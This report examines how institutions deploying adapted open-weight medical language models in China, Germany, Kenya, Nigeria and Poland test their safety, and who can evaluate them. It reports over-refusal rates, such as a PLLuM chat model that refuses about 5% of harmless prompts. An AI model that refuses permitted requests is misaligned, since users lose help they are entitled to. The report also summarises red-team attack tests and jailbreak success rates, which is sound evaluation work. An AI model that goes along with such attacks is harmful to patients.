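Methods for protecting or repairing a model help patients only if the hospital tests the model and acts on the results. Most public evidence on whether hospitals do this comes from China, where many hospitals installed open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek within weeks of release.

### China's leading hospitals

For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the official websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals in May and June 2025. They found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 hospitals. The first was at a hospital in the Sun Yat-sen University group on 10 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. A month later there were 37 deployments in 33 hospitals according to the paper's results, though the figure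 in its abstract is 37 hospitals.

The hospitals mostly wanted help with clinical work. Of the 58 deployments, many of which served several purposes, 35 were for diagnosis, 29 for clinical records, 28 for appointments and 23 for recommending treatments or medicines. Only six were for patient education, the use closest to that of the district hospital's assistant.

| What the hospital disclosed | Deployments, out of 58 |
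|---|---|
| That it ran the model privately | 37 |
| Which DeepSeek model it used | 26 |
| That it assessed the model before deployment | 21 |
| A result of that assessment | 13 |
| Risks and countermeasures | 5 |
| The test data, method or calculation | 0 |

Twelve of the 13 results were accuracy figures, and the other was a response time of under three seconds. All five disclosures that named a risk mentioned hallucination, in which the model invents false statements. Only one mentioned inappropriate recommendations, the risk that published studies of DeepSeek raised most often. Fudan University Children's Hospital said it had a framework for monitoring the model's use in clinical decisions but gave no details.

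The counts are probably a reliable record of what the hospitals published, because a second researcher checked all 348 of the first researcher's coding decisions and disagreed with only 23. The researchers added a category whenever a disclosure did not fit the existing ones. None of the categories covers refusals or harmful requests, so probably no hospital reported testing for either.

The paper's main text does not report how many hospitals fine-tuned the model, how many connected it to local documents and how many used it as released. A few probably fine-tuned it, since five hospitals listed training data selection among their safeguards and one listed fine-tuning on chains of thought (written-out reasoning). These hospitals had the most reason to compare their adapted model with the original, but none published such a comparison.

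### Accuracy claims and published studies

Jiang and colleagues compared the hospitals' accuracy figures with those from 27 studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases.

| Task | Hospitals | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90–100% | 62.0–88.9% against known answers; 75.5–92.5% as rated by experts |
| Treatment and medicines | 85–95% | 63.9–87.0% |
| Patient services and education | 86–98% | 47.5–100% |
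| Clinical records | 90–97.5% | No accuracy figures |

The hospitals' figures for diagnosis and treatment are at or above the top of the studies' range. Jiang and colleagues conclude that hospitals tend to overstate performance. This is plausible but hard to establish from these numbers, because none of the 27 studies tested a model that one of the hospitals had deployed, and the hospitals and the studies used different cases.

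The studies' scores also depend on how the researchers converted ratings to percentages. Many studies asked experts to rate answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted 1 from each average and divided by 4. An average of 4 becomes 75%, even if the experts found no wrong answers. This could make DeepSeek look less accurate in the studies than in a hospital's count of correct answers. The comparison with known answers avoids this problem, and its best study result for diagnosis (88.9%) was still below the lowest hospital figure.

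The studies used a median of 21 test cases. A model that gets 19 of 21 cases right has an accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The hospitals did not disclose how many cases they used, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for their figures.

Some of the hospitals' figures would be uninformative even with a large sample. The 100% accuracy for diagnosis comes from negative pathology sections, which are tissue samples without the disease. A model that called every section negative would also score 100% on those, but it would miss every patient who had the disease.

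### What the missing tests could mean

A hospital may have tested its model without saying so. Jiang and colleagues mention confidentiality agreements and the early stage of many deployments as possible reasons. But because so little time passed between DeepSeek's release and the hospitals' announcements, they believe most of the hospitals deployed it without a comprehensive assessment. Three weeks is long enough to run several hundred prompts and have doctors read the answers, but not to follow what happens to patients.

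An announcement that a hospital has deployed a model is also weak evidence that its doctors use it. Some hospitals may have installed the model mainly to avoid looking outdated, a pressure that Jiang and colleagues also describe. If so, the lack of testing would have done less harm so far, but staff could start relying on the model later without any new announcement.

The sample is skewed towards hospitals with money, specialists and a well-maintained website. Jiang and colleagues suspect that testing and disclosure are worse elsewhere. The Star's news report *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* put the number of Chinese hospitals using DeepSeek for diagnosis and decision support at 300 or more by early March 2025. If both counts are right, about nine in ten of those hospitals were outside the top 100, and the review did not examine them.

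### The warning of spring 2025

The same news report covered a paper in the medical journal *JAMA* by Chinese researchers, including Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools. They warned that DeepSeek's plausible but false statements could cause serious clinical harm. Some doctors might trust the model too readily, and more careful ones would have to check its output under time pressure.

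The researchers also argued that running a model on site makes the hospital responsible for security, and that many hospitals lack the cybersecurity to handle it. The hospital also becomes responsible for safety testing, which many hospitals lack the capacity to do. In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues were still asking for rules on model validation that would bind hospitals as well as developers.

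Research on DeepSeek grew quickly after the warning, but much of it was weak. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 353 articles published between January and November 2025. It classified 66.6% as low-quality evidence and 6.8% as high-quality, and found no prospective randomised trials that measured patient outcomes.

One of the better-documented uses was a locally run DeepSeek system that checked nursing records. According to *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, omissions fell from 7.19% to 1.79% and logical inconsistencies from 9.35% to 0.72%. These figures measure the quality of the records, but a hospital would also need to know how often the system flagged correct entries, because nurses who follow a false alarm could introduce an error.

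### The radiology pilot in Bonn

University Hospital Bonn in Germany has published far more about its system than any of the Chinese hospitals in the review. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital installed DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on a server with eight A100 GPUs. Engineers compressed the model by quantization but did not fine-tune it.

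Most of the technical testing concerned privacy. The hospital wanted to use patients' records without removing their names, so the engineers designed the system assuming an attacker might get inside it. Automated tests checked that the software could not reach the public internet, that the firewall allowed only listed exceptions, and that the system shut itself down if a forbidden connection became possible. The system passed every test, and monitoring detected no breach during the pilot.

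Five parts of the hospital had to approve the system:

- The board of directors provided the money and the formal basis for running it.
- The data protection officer required an assessment of how data moved through the system and limited the storage of chats to 30 days.
- The information security officer carried out a live audit.
- The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use was voluntary and that managers did not collect statistics on individual staff.
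- The compliance department made a training course compulsory for anyone who wanted access.

Any of these offices could have delayed the service, and safety capacity requires that kind of authority. The process also took a lot of staff time, and the district hospital may not have a separate person for each role.

For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists could use the model in their daily work through ten prepared prompts. Afterwards they reported any critical error they had seen, meaning a fabrication, omission or false statement that could harm a patient if not corrected.

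| Task | Radiologists who used it | Radiologists who reported a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a report | 18 | 2 |
| Drafting a report's conclusion | 16 | 3 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 0 |
| Applying a radiology guideline | 10 | 0 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 0 |
| Restructuring a CT report | 5 | 1 |
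| Writing an email | 5 | 0 |
| Translating | 2 | 0 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks existing text than when it produces new content, such as a conclusion. This is sensible, but the pilot gives it limited support because restructuring a CT report also involves reworking existing text, and one of the five people who used the model for this task saw a critical error.

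The zeros are weak evidence too. Even if 35% of all radiologists would have met a critical error when simplifying reports, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of seven users did. The table also counts radiologists instead of answers, so it gives no error rate per answer, and it leaves out any error a radiologist didn't notice. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on users' reports and had no independent panel check the output.

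The paper reports no test of how the model responds to harmful requests and no comparison between the compressed model and the original. These omissions matter less for radiologists, who can check a draft against the images, than they would for patients. But the pilot covered 22 people in one department, and the hospital now offers the system to more than 10,000 employees.

The software is designed to let the hospital replace the model without changing the security arrangements. The privacy tests therefore remain useful after an upgrade, but the radiologists' findings apply only to the model they used. The hospital has published the software, including settings for smaller models that run on one consumer GPU. Another hospital could reuse the isolation tests with little effort, but it would have to repeat the clinical evaluation with its own model. Nahm and colleagues also list differences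 between practices among the main problems in governing local models.

### Smaller clinics and text messages in Kenya

Smaller providers in China also use DeepSeek. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* cites a survey of general practitioners in Zhejiang Province in which 64.3% said they actively used it. The survey counted doctors, who can use a public chatbot without their clinic installing anything. If many do, perhaps no institution considers itself responsible for testing the model.

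In Kenya, Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service that is closer to what the district hospital wants. PROMPTS began by sending appointment reminders to pregnant women, who wrote back with questions. It now receives 15,000 questions a day in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi dialect that mixes the two, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* describes the model that PROMPTS uses, UlizaMama, which Jacaranda adapted from Llama 3.

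Jacaranda's technology director, Jay Patel, told Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* that one model writes each answer, a second scores it, and the service sends it only if it passes a score of 90%. The 90% is a pass mark, so it doesn't mean that 90% of answers are correct. How well this check protects patients depends on how often the second model agrees with nurses, especially about whether an answer is missing a warning.

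Jacaranda's service flags about 7% of its 15,000 daily messages, or about 1,050, as possibly urgent and sends them to nurses, who can phone the woman who sent the message. Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to monitor the service, audit answers and respond around the clock. If all 18 worked every day, each would have about 58 flagged messages per eight-hour shift, or one every eight minutes, in addition to auditing answers. Few hospitals could add that workload to their nurses' existing duties.

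Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher whom NPR interviewed, asked whether anyone would notice if the system treated an urgent message as routine. To find out, nurses would have to read a random sample of the messages that the system did not flag. If they read 300 and found no emergencies, the true share of emergencies among the unflagged messages would probably be below 1%. With 13,950 such messages a day, that could mean up to 140 women a day. To lower that limit to 14, nurses would have to read about 3,000 messages without finding an emergency.

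A randomised trial tested what appears to be an earlier form of the service. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* describes a help desk that sorted messages by subject and urgency and sent automated guidance in about 86% of cases, but it does not describe a language model writing the answers. Evidence that the earlier service helped women is a reason to keep offering it, but Jacaranda needs separate evidence that UlizaMama's answers are safe.

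Jacaranda has built versions of the service for speakers of Twi and Hausa, and Patel told the Rockefeller Foundation that his team was working on linking a woman's second question to her first. Both changes call for new tests, since the language and the length of a conversation can each affect safety.

*Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* reports a retrospective review of a system used in Kenya. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics that used a language model between July and September 2024. They found hallucinations in 50 records (3.4%), mostly wrongly expanded abbreviations or drug names. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 62%. A clinic could review an open-weight model the same way if it keeps the records and has physicians available to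 read them.

### Two adapted models in Nigeria

The most useful comparison for the district hospital comes from HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots on maternal health and vaccination. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for each subject. For each subject, they put 100 questions to the fine-tuned model and to the original. Two doctors rated the answers without knowing which model had written them and flagged any critical problems.

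| Problem flagged | Maternal: starting model | Maternal: adapted model | Vaccination: starting model | Vaccination: adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical error | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concern | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Unsuitable for the setting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

The maternal model had half as many problems as the starting model, and the vaccination model had nearly three times as many. About two-thirds of the safety concerns about the vaccination model involved bad advice on the cold chain, the system that keeps vaccines at the right temperature. One doctor noted that the model underestimated the time limits on using a mixed vaccine during a power cut.

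The deterioration is better established than the improvement. If the starting and adapted models were equally likely to cause each problem, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 would occur about 19% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 38 to 13 about 0.06% of the time. These calculations assume the problems are independent, which they may not be, since both doctors could have flagged the same answer. However, the maternal model scored significantly higher on the doctors' ratings, including for safety.

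Ajibade and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. Doctors compiled about 32% of the 36,000 maternal examples. The vaccination model had only 9,000 examples, none from clinicians, and GPT-4o wrote about 89% of them from web pages. Since the datasets differed in size, subject and origin, the experiment cannot separate these causes. It does show that an organisation can produce one better model and one worse one from the same starting model and training settings.

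Other ways of testing could have missed the vaccination model's faults. Its average safety rating fell only from 4.29 to 3.98 out of 5, because most answers were still acceptable. When the doctors rated how much they liked each answer, the vaccination model and the starting model scored almost the same (4.16 and 4.14), so a hospital that asked its staff only which version they preferred would have had no reason to reject the vaccination model.

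Both doctors work for HelpMum and co-wrote the paper, so the evaluation was not independent. Bias is less of a concern because the evaluation was blinded and the result was unfavourable to HelpMum's own vaccination model. Language models wrote the questions, which may be clearer than the ones mothers send. The evaluation included no harmful requests, so it is unknown whether either adapted model refuses them less often than Llama does.

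Each doctor had 400 answers to rate, which would take about 13 hours at two minutes an answer. A district hospital could manage that before launching an assistant, but it would also need someone with the authority to act on the result. The paper gives web addresses for both adapted models and does not report that HelpMum corrected or withdrew the vaccination model.

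## What ministries and universities have tested and disclosed

HelpMum adapted its two models for its own chatbots, but ministries and universities often publish their models for others to build on. A fault they miss can therefore spread to institutions that had no part in the training. If the district hospital were in northern Nigeria, it might start from the government's model, N-ATLaS, because its patients speak Hausa.

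### The N-ATLaS model card

Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy and Awarri, a technology company in Lagos, released N-ATLaS, an AI model for Nigerian languages, in September 2025. The ministry's launch statement, *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri*, presents it as a platform for education, health, commerce and governance. Awarri's lead engineer, Sunday Afariogun, said in TechCabal's *The FG released an AI model for Nigerian languages* that the first release was for developers. The company hopes these developers will build services for patients, farmers and students.

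Those developers have to rely on the model card, the documentation published with a model. Awarri's card, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, describes a version of "Llama-3 8B" fine-tuned on about 392 million tokens. The training set has roughly 318,000 examples in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Awarri took some examples from Nigerian news sites and translated others from public datasets using Google Translate and OpenAI's models. The team checked translations by hand and removed toxic content.

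Removing toxic content is sensible, but the filter may also have removed harmful requests paired with good refusals. The card does not describe how the filter treated them.

Most of the card's evidence comes from people who rated the model's answers out of 5.

| | English | Hausa | Yoruba | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,662 | 140 | 542 | 296 |
| Fluency | 4.30 | 4.23 | 2.71 | 3.89 |
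| Accuracy | 4.23 | 3.72 | 3.13 | 3.92 |
| Usefulness | 4.09 | 5.00 | 4.03 | 3.84 |
| Bias and fairness | 3.18 | 1.11 | 2.23 | 4.01 |
| Stated average | 4.21 | 3.98 | 2.69 | 3.87 |

The card does not define the scale for its bias and fairness scores. Hausa scored 1.11, so if raters used whole numbers from 1 to 5, about nine in ten must have given it the lowest mark. That is alarming if 5 means fair, but if 5 means heavily biased, Hausa has the best result and Igbo the worst. The card's limitations mention "some bias issues" without naming a language, which fits either reading.

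Other figures also need explaining. One language averaged 5.00 for usefulness over 140 evaluations, which means every rater gave it full marks, but it scored only 3.72 for accuracy. The six Hausa scores, including coherence (3.70) and relevance (3.76), have a simple average of 3.59, not the stated 3.98, and the Yoruba scores average 3.04, not 2.69. Awarri may have collected different numbers of ratings for each question and weighted the averages accordingly. An evaluator would need the individual ratings, the prompts and the instructions to raters before relying on any of these figures.

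The N-ATLaS model card reports no test of refusals or harmful answers in any language. It lists reinforcement learning with human feedback, a form of preference training, as future work. The mobile operators' association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi later included N-ATLaS in a public challenge, which GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes.

Awarri could probably have afforded the missing test, since it collected 2,640 evaluations and a few hundred of them could have covered harmful requests. A shortage of suitable prompts is a more plausible reason. A Nigerian language researcher told TechCabal that it was hard even to decide what a good benchmark would be in Nigeria. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, has since published a refusal test that gives a model matched harmful requests in English and in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo or Igala.

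### The independent capability test

*How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (November 2025) provides the reproducible comparison that the model card lacks. It compares N-ATLaS with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a short version of AfroBench, a test suite for 64 African languages (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023). Both models received their normal chat format and no worked examples.

The table's averages match the printed scores for six tasks, including school mathematics and sorting news by topic. They leave out translation, where N-ATLaS also improved greatly. The last column uses the same scores without the reading test.

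| Language | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | N-ATLaS | Gain | Gain without reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.8 | 62.8 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Hausa | 28.9 | 44.1 | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| Igbo | 27.7 | 38.7 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Yoruba | 24.4 | 38.4 | 14.0 | 14.3 |

Without the reading test, most of N-ATLaS's English gain over Llama disappears, while its gains in the Nigerian languages hardly change. Llama scored only 30.8% on that test in English, where guessing would give 25%. Llama 3 reads English much better than that, so the test's format probably put it at a disadvantage. N-ATLaS scored lower than Llama in English mathematics (60.9% against 66.5%).

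The Hausa score did improve, but 44.1% is still low for a model meant to support public services. TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* repeats Awarri's claim of over 80% accuracy across its languages without naming a test. The claim may refer to the speech-recognition models released alongside the text model.

One printed example shows why native speakers should check the questions as well as the answers. In the English question, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, a total of 540 metres. The Hausa translation mistakenly has him running only 60 metres three times a week, so the correct answer is 180 metres. N-ATLaS gave that answer, but the article counts it as an error.

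### Which Llama did Awarri start from?

The card does not specify whether Awarri fine-tuned Meta's base model or its instruction-tuned one. The capability test used the instruction-tuned version as the assumed starting point and also included the base model.

Awarri may have started from Llama 3.1 rather than the original Llama 3. According to the card, N-ATLaS has 131,072 token positions, the same as Llama 3.1, while the original Llama 3 has 8,192. The card's sample output also begins with a header that Meta's chat format for Llama 3.1 inserts, giving a knowledge cut-off of December 2023. If Awarri did start from Llama 3.1, the gains attributed to its training in the capability test may include improvements that Meta had already made.

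Which version of Llama Awarri started from affects the size of the capability gain and could reverse the conclusion about safety. On the MedHarm test of harmful medical requests described earlier, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 59.7% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 1.6%. If N-ATLaS were to give unsafe answers to 20% of the same requests, Awarri's training would have cut unsafe answers by two-thirds if it started from the base model, but made them about 12 times as common if it started from the instruction-tuned model.

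If the training removed refusals that Meta had put in, an engineer could try halving the weight changes or applying SafeLoRA, both of which require the exact starting weights. If the model never had refusals, someone has to add them through further training.

A hospital can measure how often N-ATLaS would give its patients harmful answers in Hausa, but it can't tell whether Awarri's training caused them without knowing which model Awarri started from. Awarri could name that model on the model card. Otherwise, an engineer could probably identify it by subtracting each candidate's weights from those of N-ATLaS, since ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves a model closest to the one it came from.

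### What the terms leave to the user

Awarri releases N-ATLaS "as-is", with no warranty, and neither the company nor the ministry accepts liability for damage from its use. The terms prohibit harmful uses such as fraud and require users to report accuracy, bias and limitations openly. A hospital that installs the model is therefore responsible for finding and publishing its faults, and for any damage they cause.

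The terms give the hospital little help with this. Their list of known limitations covers accents, children's speech, mixed languages and background noise, nearly all of which concern the speech models. The list does not mention false medical advice or harmful requests.

The model is free to use only up to 1,000 active users in any 30 days. A hospital whose assistant served 34 different patients a day would pass that limit within a month and need a commercial licence from Awarri and the ministry. Even a small city's public information service would need one, although the model card lists government services among the intended uses.

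The cap may limit how many people an untested model can harm, but it also means the institutions using the model for free tend to be small, with few people to test it. A larger institution that has to negotiate a licence can at least ask for the name of the starting model, refusal test results in each language and a promise to report faults.

Users have to share contact details before they download the model, so Awarri could warn them about a fault. The warning might not reach people who use modified copies that other developers have published. The model's page listed six quantized versions and two adapters, along with 259 downloads in the previous month.

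Awarri and the ministry can revoke the rights of a user who breaks the terms, but they can't delete the files the user has downloaded. The ministry leads oversight of the model and Awarri maintains it, yet the terms set no safety standard for updates.

N-ATLaS already has more influence than its downloads suggest. In December 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* called it a noteworthy step towards public AI infrastructure. In July 2026, five African governments launched ATLAS Umoja AI, a programme for sharing data and expertise on African-language models. Nigeria's minister described N-ATLaS as the programme's first step, according to GSMA (2026). If the partners reuse N-ATLaS's training data, their models could have the same gaps.

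### A government chatbot with less documentation

In May 2026, the same ministry launched GovGuide Nigeria, a public platform that answers questions about government services by voice and text in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria unveils AI public services platform* reports that it covers more than 35 ministries and 60 agencies.

GovGuide uses Meta's Llama models. FMCIDE's launch statement does not mention N-ATLaS, the version of Llama, any changes to its weights, or any tests before launch. It also leaves some doubt about who would have done the testing. TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026) describes Meta as the builder, but Meta's representative credited the Nigerian company Publica AI.

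The public evidence on GovGuide's behaviour is little more than a single comparison. Brandspur's *GovGuide Nigeria Sparks Debate Over AI Accuracy, Public Trust And Digital Governance* (2026) compares how GovGuide, ChatGPT and Gemini answered a question about the name of a director at the central bank. ChatGPT and Gemini suggested a name, while GovGuide declined and referred the user to the bank. GovGuide's answer was safer, but one question is not enough to establish how often it behaves this way, or whether it does so in Hausa.

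Britain's government has disclosed more about how it tests its own chatbot. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated monitoring that flags possible safety problems for people to review, and systematic reading of conversation logs. Nigeria's ministry could do both with an open-weight model.

### Poland's PLLuM

Poland's digital ministry funded PLLuM, a family of 18 Polish models. Six research institutions, led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology, began releasing the models in early 2025. In *PLLuM*, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) give the starting checkpoint of nearly every model they trained, including failed experiments. Their eight-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

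They trained that base model on openly licensed text, mostly in Polish, and then on questions and answers to produce an "instruct" version. Preference training turned this into a "chat" version. They then tested both versions with 18,656 harmful prompts in Polish. A language model wrote these prompts in ten styles of attack and included slang, dialect and typing errors. A Llama Guard model labelled the answers. They also used 9,724 harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. All results are percentages.

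| Model | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.66 | 0.86 |
| PLLuM 8B, instruct | 78.60 | 1.20 |
| PLLuM 8B, chat | 0.76 | 5.27 |
| Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22.27 | 0.36 |
| PLLuM 70B, instruct | 70.69 | 0.36 |
| PLLuM 70B, chat | 0.79 | 5.22 |

Kocoń and colleagues describe Meta's instruction-tuned models as the ones theirs were based on, but their own list of checkpoints shows that PLLuM started from the base models. Comparing PLLuM with the instruction-tuned models therefore doesn't show that Polish training raised attack success from about 20% to nearly 79%. Some of the medical comparisons have the same flaw.

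The fall from 78.60% to 0.76% is a proper before-and-after comparison, because the chat version came from the instruct version. The test may overstate the improvement, though. Kocoń and colleagues credit it to training on adversarial prompts, and if those resembled the test prompts, the model would do less well against unfamiliar attacks. The improvement also came with more over-refusal. Out of 1,000 harmless questions, the chat version would refuse about 53 and Meta's model about nine.

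These results are a reason to test N-ATLaS for safety. Awarri stopped after training it on questions and answers, the stage at which PLLuM's models failed the safety test. If Awarri also started from a base model, N-ATLaS could be similarly unsafe. The results don't establish that it is, because the two teams used different data and N-ATLaS may have started from a model that already refused harmful requests.

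The Polish team also had reason to test in Polish. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.32% of the English prompts and 24.27% of the Polish prompts in a newly written set. The prompts differed between the two languages, so language may not explain the whole gap.

### Choosing the right PLLuM file

Even with good documentation, an institution can download the wrong version of PLLuM. The instruct and chat versions are both public, and their file names differ only in the last word. Kocoń and colleagues recommend the chat versions where safety matters, but also describe the instruct versions as suitable for user-facing applications. Their claim that PLLuM models keep attack success below 1.5% is true only of the chat versions.

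One test of public-administration work adds to the risk of confusion, because the eight-billion-parameter instruct version scored 92.9% for "safety" on it, yet gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the attacks. The team wrote 100 questions for the test and supplied each model with passages from Polish government websites. The instruct version scored 85.8% overall, compared with 65.7% for Meta's model.

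The two results do not conflict, because the test behind the 92.9% score defines "safety" much more narrowly. The model had to decline to answer when the passages did not contain the answer, and to avoid offensive words. The printed scores imply that the test had 28 checks, only two of them for offensive language. A ministry official who saw this score but not the other result could choose a dangerous model for a public service.

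PLLuM also has a guard system that screens messages and removes personal details. An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items for it, and the system classified 94% of them correctly. This figure applies to the complete system, so a hospital that downloads only the model cannot rely on it.

The project had far more resources than most institutions. Its team used two clusters with a total of over 700 data-centre GPUs and collected about 100,000 preference examples. Awarri, by contrast, told TechCabal that it relied on Amazon's and Google's cloud services because Nigeria lacked suitable data centres. Other governments could copy Poland's practice of naming checkpoints and testing each version, which costs much less than its training did.

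PLLuM is a single, unusually well-documented project, so it is weak evidence about government models in general. Latam-GPT, a regional project led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, could be a useful second case. An institution considering the model should ask which checkpoint the developers started from and how the exact version on offer performs on harmful and harmless requests in Spanish or Portuguese.

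### Universities that build, host and study models

Universities differ widely in how much control they have over the models they work with. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it from scratch and published both base and instruction-tuned versions, so anyone who adapts it can name and retest the starting model. This openness allows outsiders to find out where a weakness began, but it does not make Apertus safe in every language, as its multilingual scores show.

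Other universities host models that someone else has trained. GWDG, a computing centre that serves the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, runs Chat AI, which gives staff and students access to open-weight models. Even a host that doesn't change the weights can affect what a model refuses through its choice of model, system prompt and quantization. If users can write their own system prompts, a test of the default settings covers only some of the behaviour they will see.

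There is little evidence on what university hosts test before they offer a model. The best-documented example, the Bonn hospital service, reported no refusal test. Hosts replace their models often, so a safety result can go out of date within months. A useful disclosure would give the exact model file, the settings and the date of the last test.

A third group of researchers studies safety without running a service. It includes the Seoul National University team that tested the Thai and Nordic models. Some model builders also study safety. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, shares authors with PLLuM, so PLLuM has safety expertise that few adapting institutions have.

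Outside researchers choose what to study and may not test what a hospital needs to know. The capability test of N-ATLaS appeared within two months of the model's release because AfroBench and the software to run it already existed. The test covered mathematics, translation and news topics but no harmful requests, so a hospital that read both the test and the model card would still not know whether N-ATLaS refuses to explain a fatal overdose in Hausa.

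## Who is able, and who is obliged, to evaluate an adapted model

The missing test of N-ATLaS needs people who read Hausa, know medicine, can run two models side by side and have nothing to lose from a bad result. Few organisations meet all four requirements. In the district hospital's case, the hospital sees the patients' questions, the university group knows how it trained the model, and the developer knows how it taught the starting model to refuse.

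### What each candidate can see

| Candidate | What it can see | Skill and independence | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The starting model's weights, training data and safety tests | Highly skilled; wants a good result | The adapted model and how patients use it |
| Adapting institution | The adapted file, patient records, conversations and complaints | Knows medicine and the language; often lacks machine-learning staff; wants its project to succeed | Where a fault began, if it does not know the starting checkpoint |
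| Supplier | Both sets of weights, the new training data and the settings | Technically skilled; has a product to deliver | Clinical quality, and what happens after delivery |
| Regulator | Whatever documents and access the law lets it demand | Independent, with legal power; may have few people who can test a language model | Answers in languages its staff do not read |
| National AI safety institute | Public weights, and some unreleased models | Skilled at adversarial testing; independent of the hospital | Local clinical practice |
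| University group | Public weights, and any data the hospital shares | Skill varies; independent unless it trained the model | Daily use, unless the hospital shares its records |
| Affected users | The answers they receive | Independent; know their own language and circumstances | What an answer left out |

The original developer has the most skill but knows little about the finished service. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight developers generally cannot watch for misuse or enforce their rules the way a company running a closed model can. Researchers also struggle to track where open-weight models spread. Meta would learn that the hospital's assistant omits the ibuprofen warning only if somebody reported it.

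In the hospital's case, the university group is also the supplier, because it fine-tuned the model, so it has a reason to hope the test finds no problems. The hospital could reduce this conflict of interest by using blind ratings, as HelpMum did, or by asking a second university to run the test.

Open weights let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission, which can be hard to get. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, says in the Brookings essay that requests for access to models met with scepticism. But an outside group cannot test the service that patients use unless the hospital agrees to share the system prompt, leaflets and conversations.

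Patients can report answers that are rude, unintelligible or plainly wrong. They are much less likely to report a missing warning, because they don't know it should have been there. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

### What model cards leave out

An outside evaluator usually learns about a model from its model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a public repository, as of January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 named a licence, but only 376 had fields specifically about safety, and only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

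The paper's counts of safety topics are probably too high. The researchers searched model cards for keywords, and the most common matches were for information security (288 models) and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256). Both keyword lists include "capabilities", so a card that mentioned a model's coding capabilities would count towards both.

Popular models were no better documented than others. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many keywords a model card contained. The developer's habits mattered more, and cards from Meta and Google contained more keywords than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models.

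Many model cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but do not describe the test, the failures or the prompts that caused them. Cards also rarely record in a standard form which other models wrote or scored the training data. This matters because a model can pick up those models' behavior. For example, GPT-4o wrote most of the training examples for HelpMum's vaccination model, so it may have influenced how cautious that model is.

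### A safety card that expires

Chae and colleagues propose a Safety Card, a form that a developer would complete for each release. The developer would list the exact base checkpoint, any continued pretraining or merging, and every model that supplied training data or feedback. They would also describe how they trained the model to be safe and state whether anyone had compared its safety with the base model's.

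Another part of the form records how the model responded to harmful requests that were made directly, paraphrased, framed as role-play, spread over several messages or written as jailbreaks. The developer gives the date, the judge and the size of the test set. Separate checklists for medical advice and self-harm cover points such as whether the model refers users to professionals.

The card applies to one release and checkpoint and is no longer valid once someone alters the model. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. The template recommends at least a spot check of the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor.

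The hospital's university group would therefore keep the developer's account of the starting model and describe the nurses' 3,000 answers, the LoRA training and the merge. It could not copy the developer's refusal results, so it would have to test the adapted model or state that nobody had. A completed card for N-ATLaS would also have listed the version of Llama that Awarri started from.

The template is less useful for reporting safety by language. It includes a box to tick if nobody has systematically tested safety across languages, but it has no place for results in each language. Its list of changes that call for a new evaluation includes distillation and merging but not quantization, although the hospital will install a quantized file. Benchmark scores are optional, so a developer could complete most of the card without publishing a measured refusal rate.

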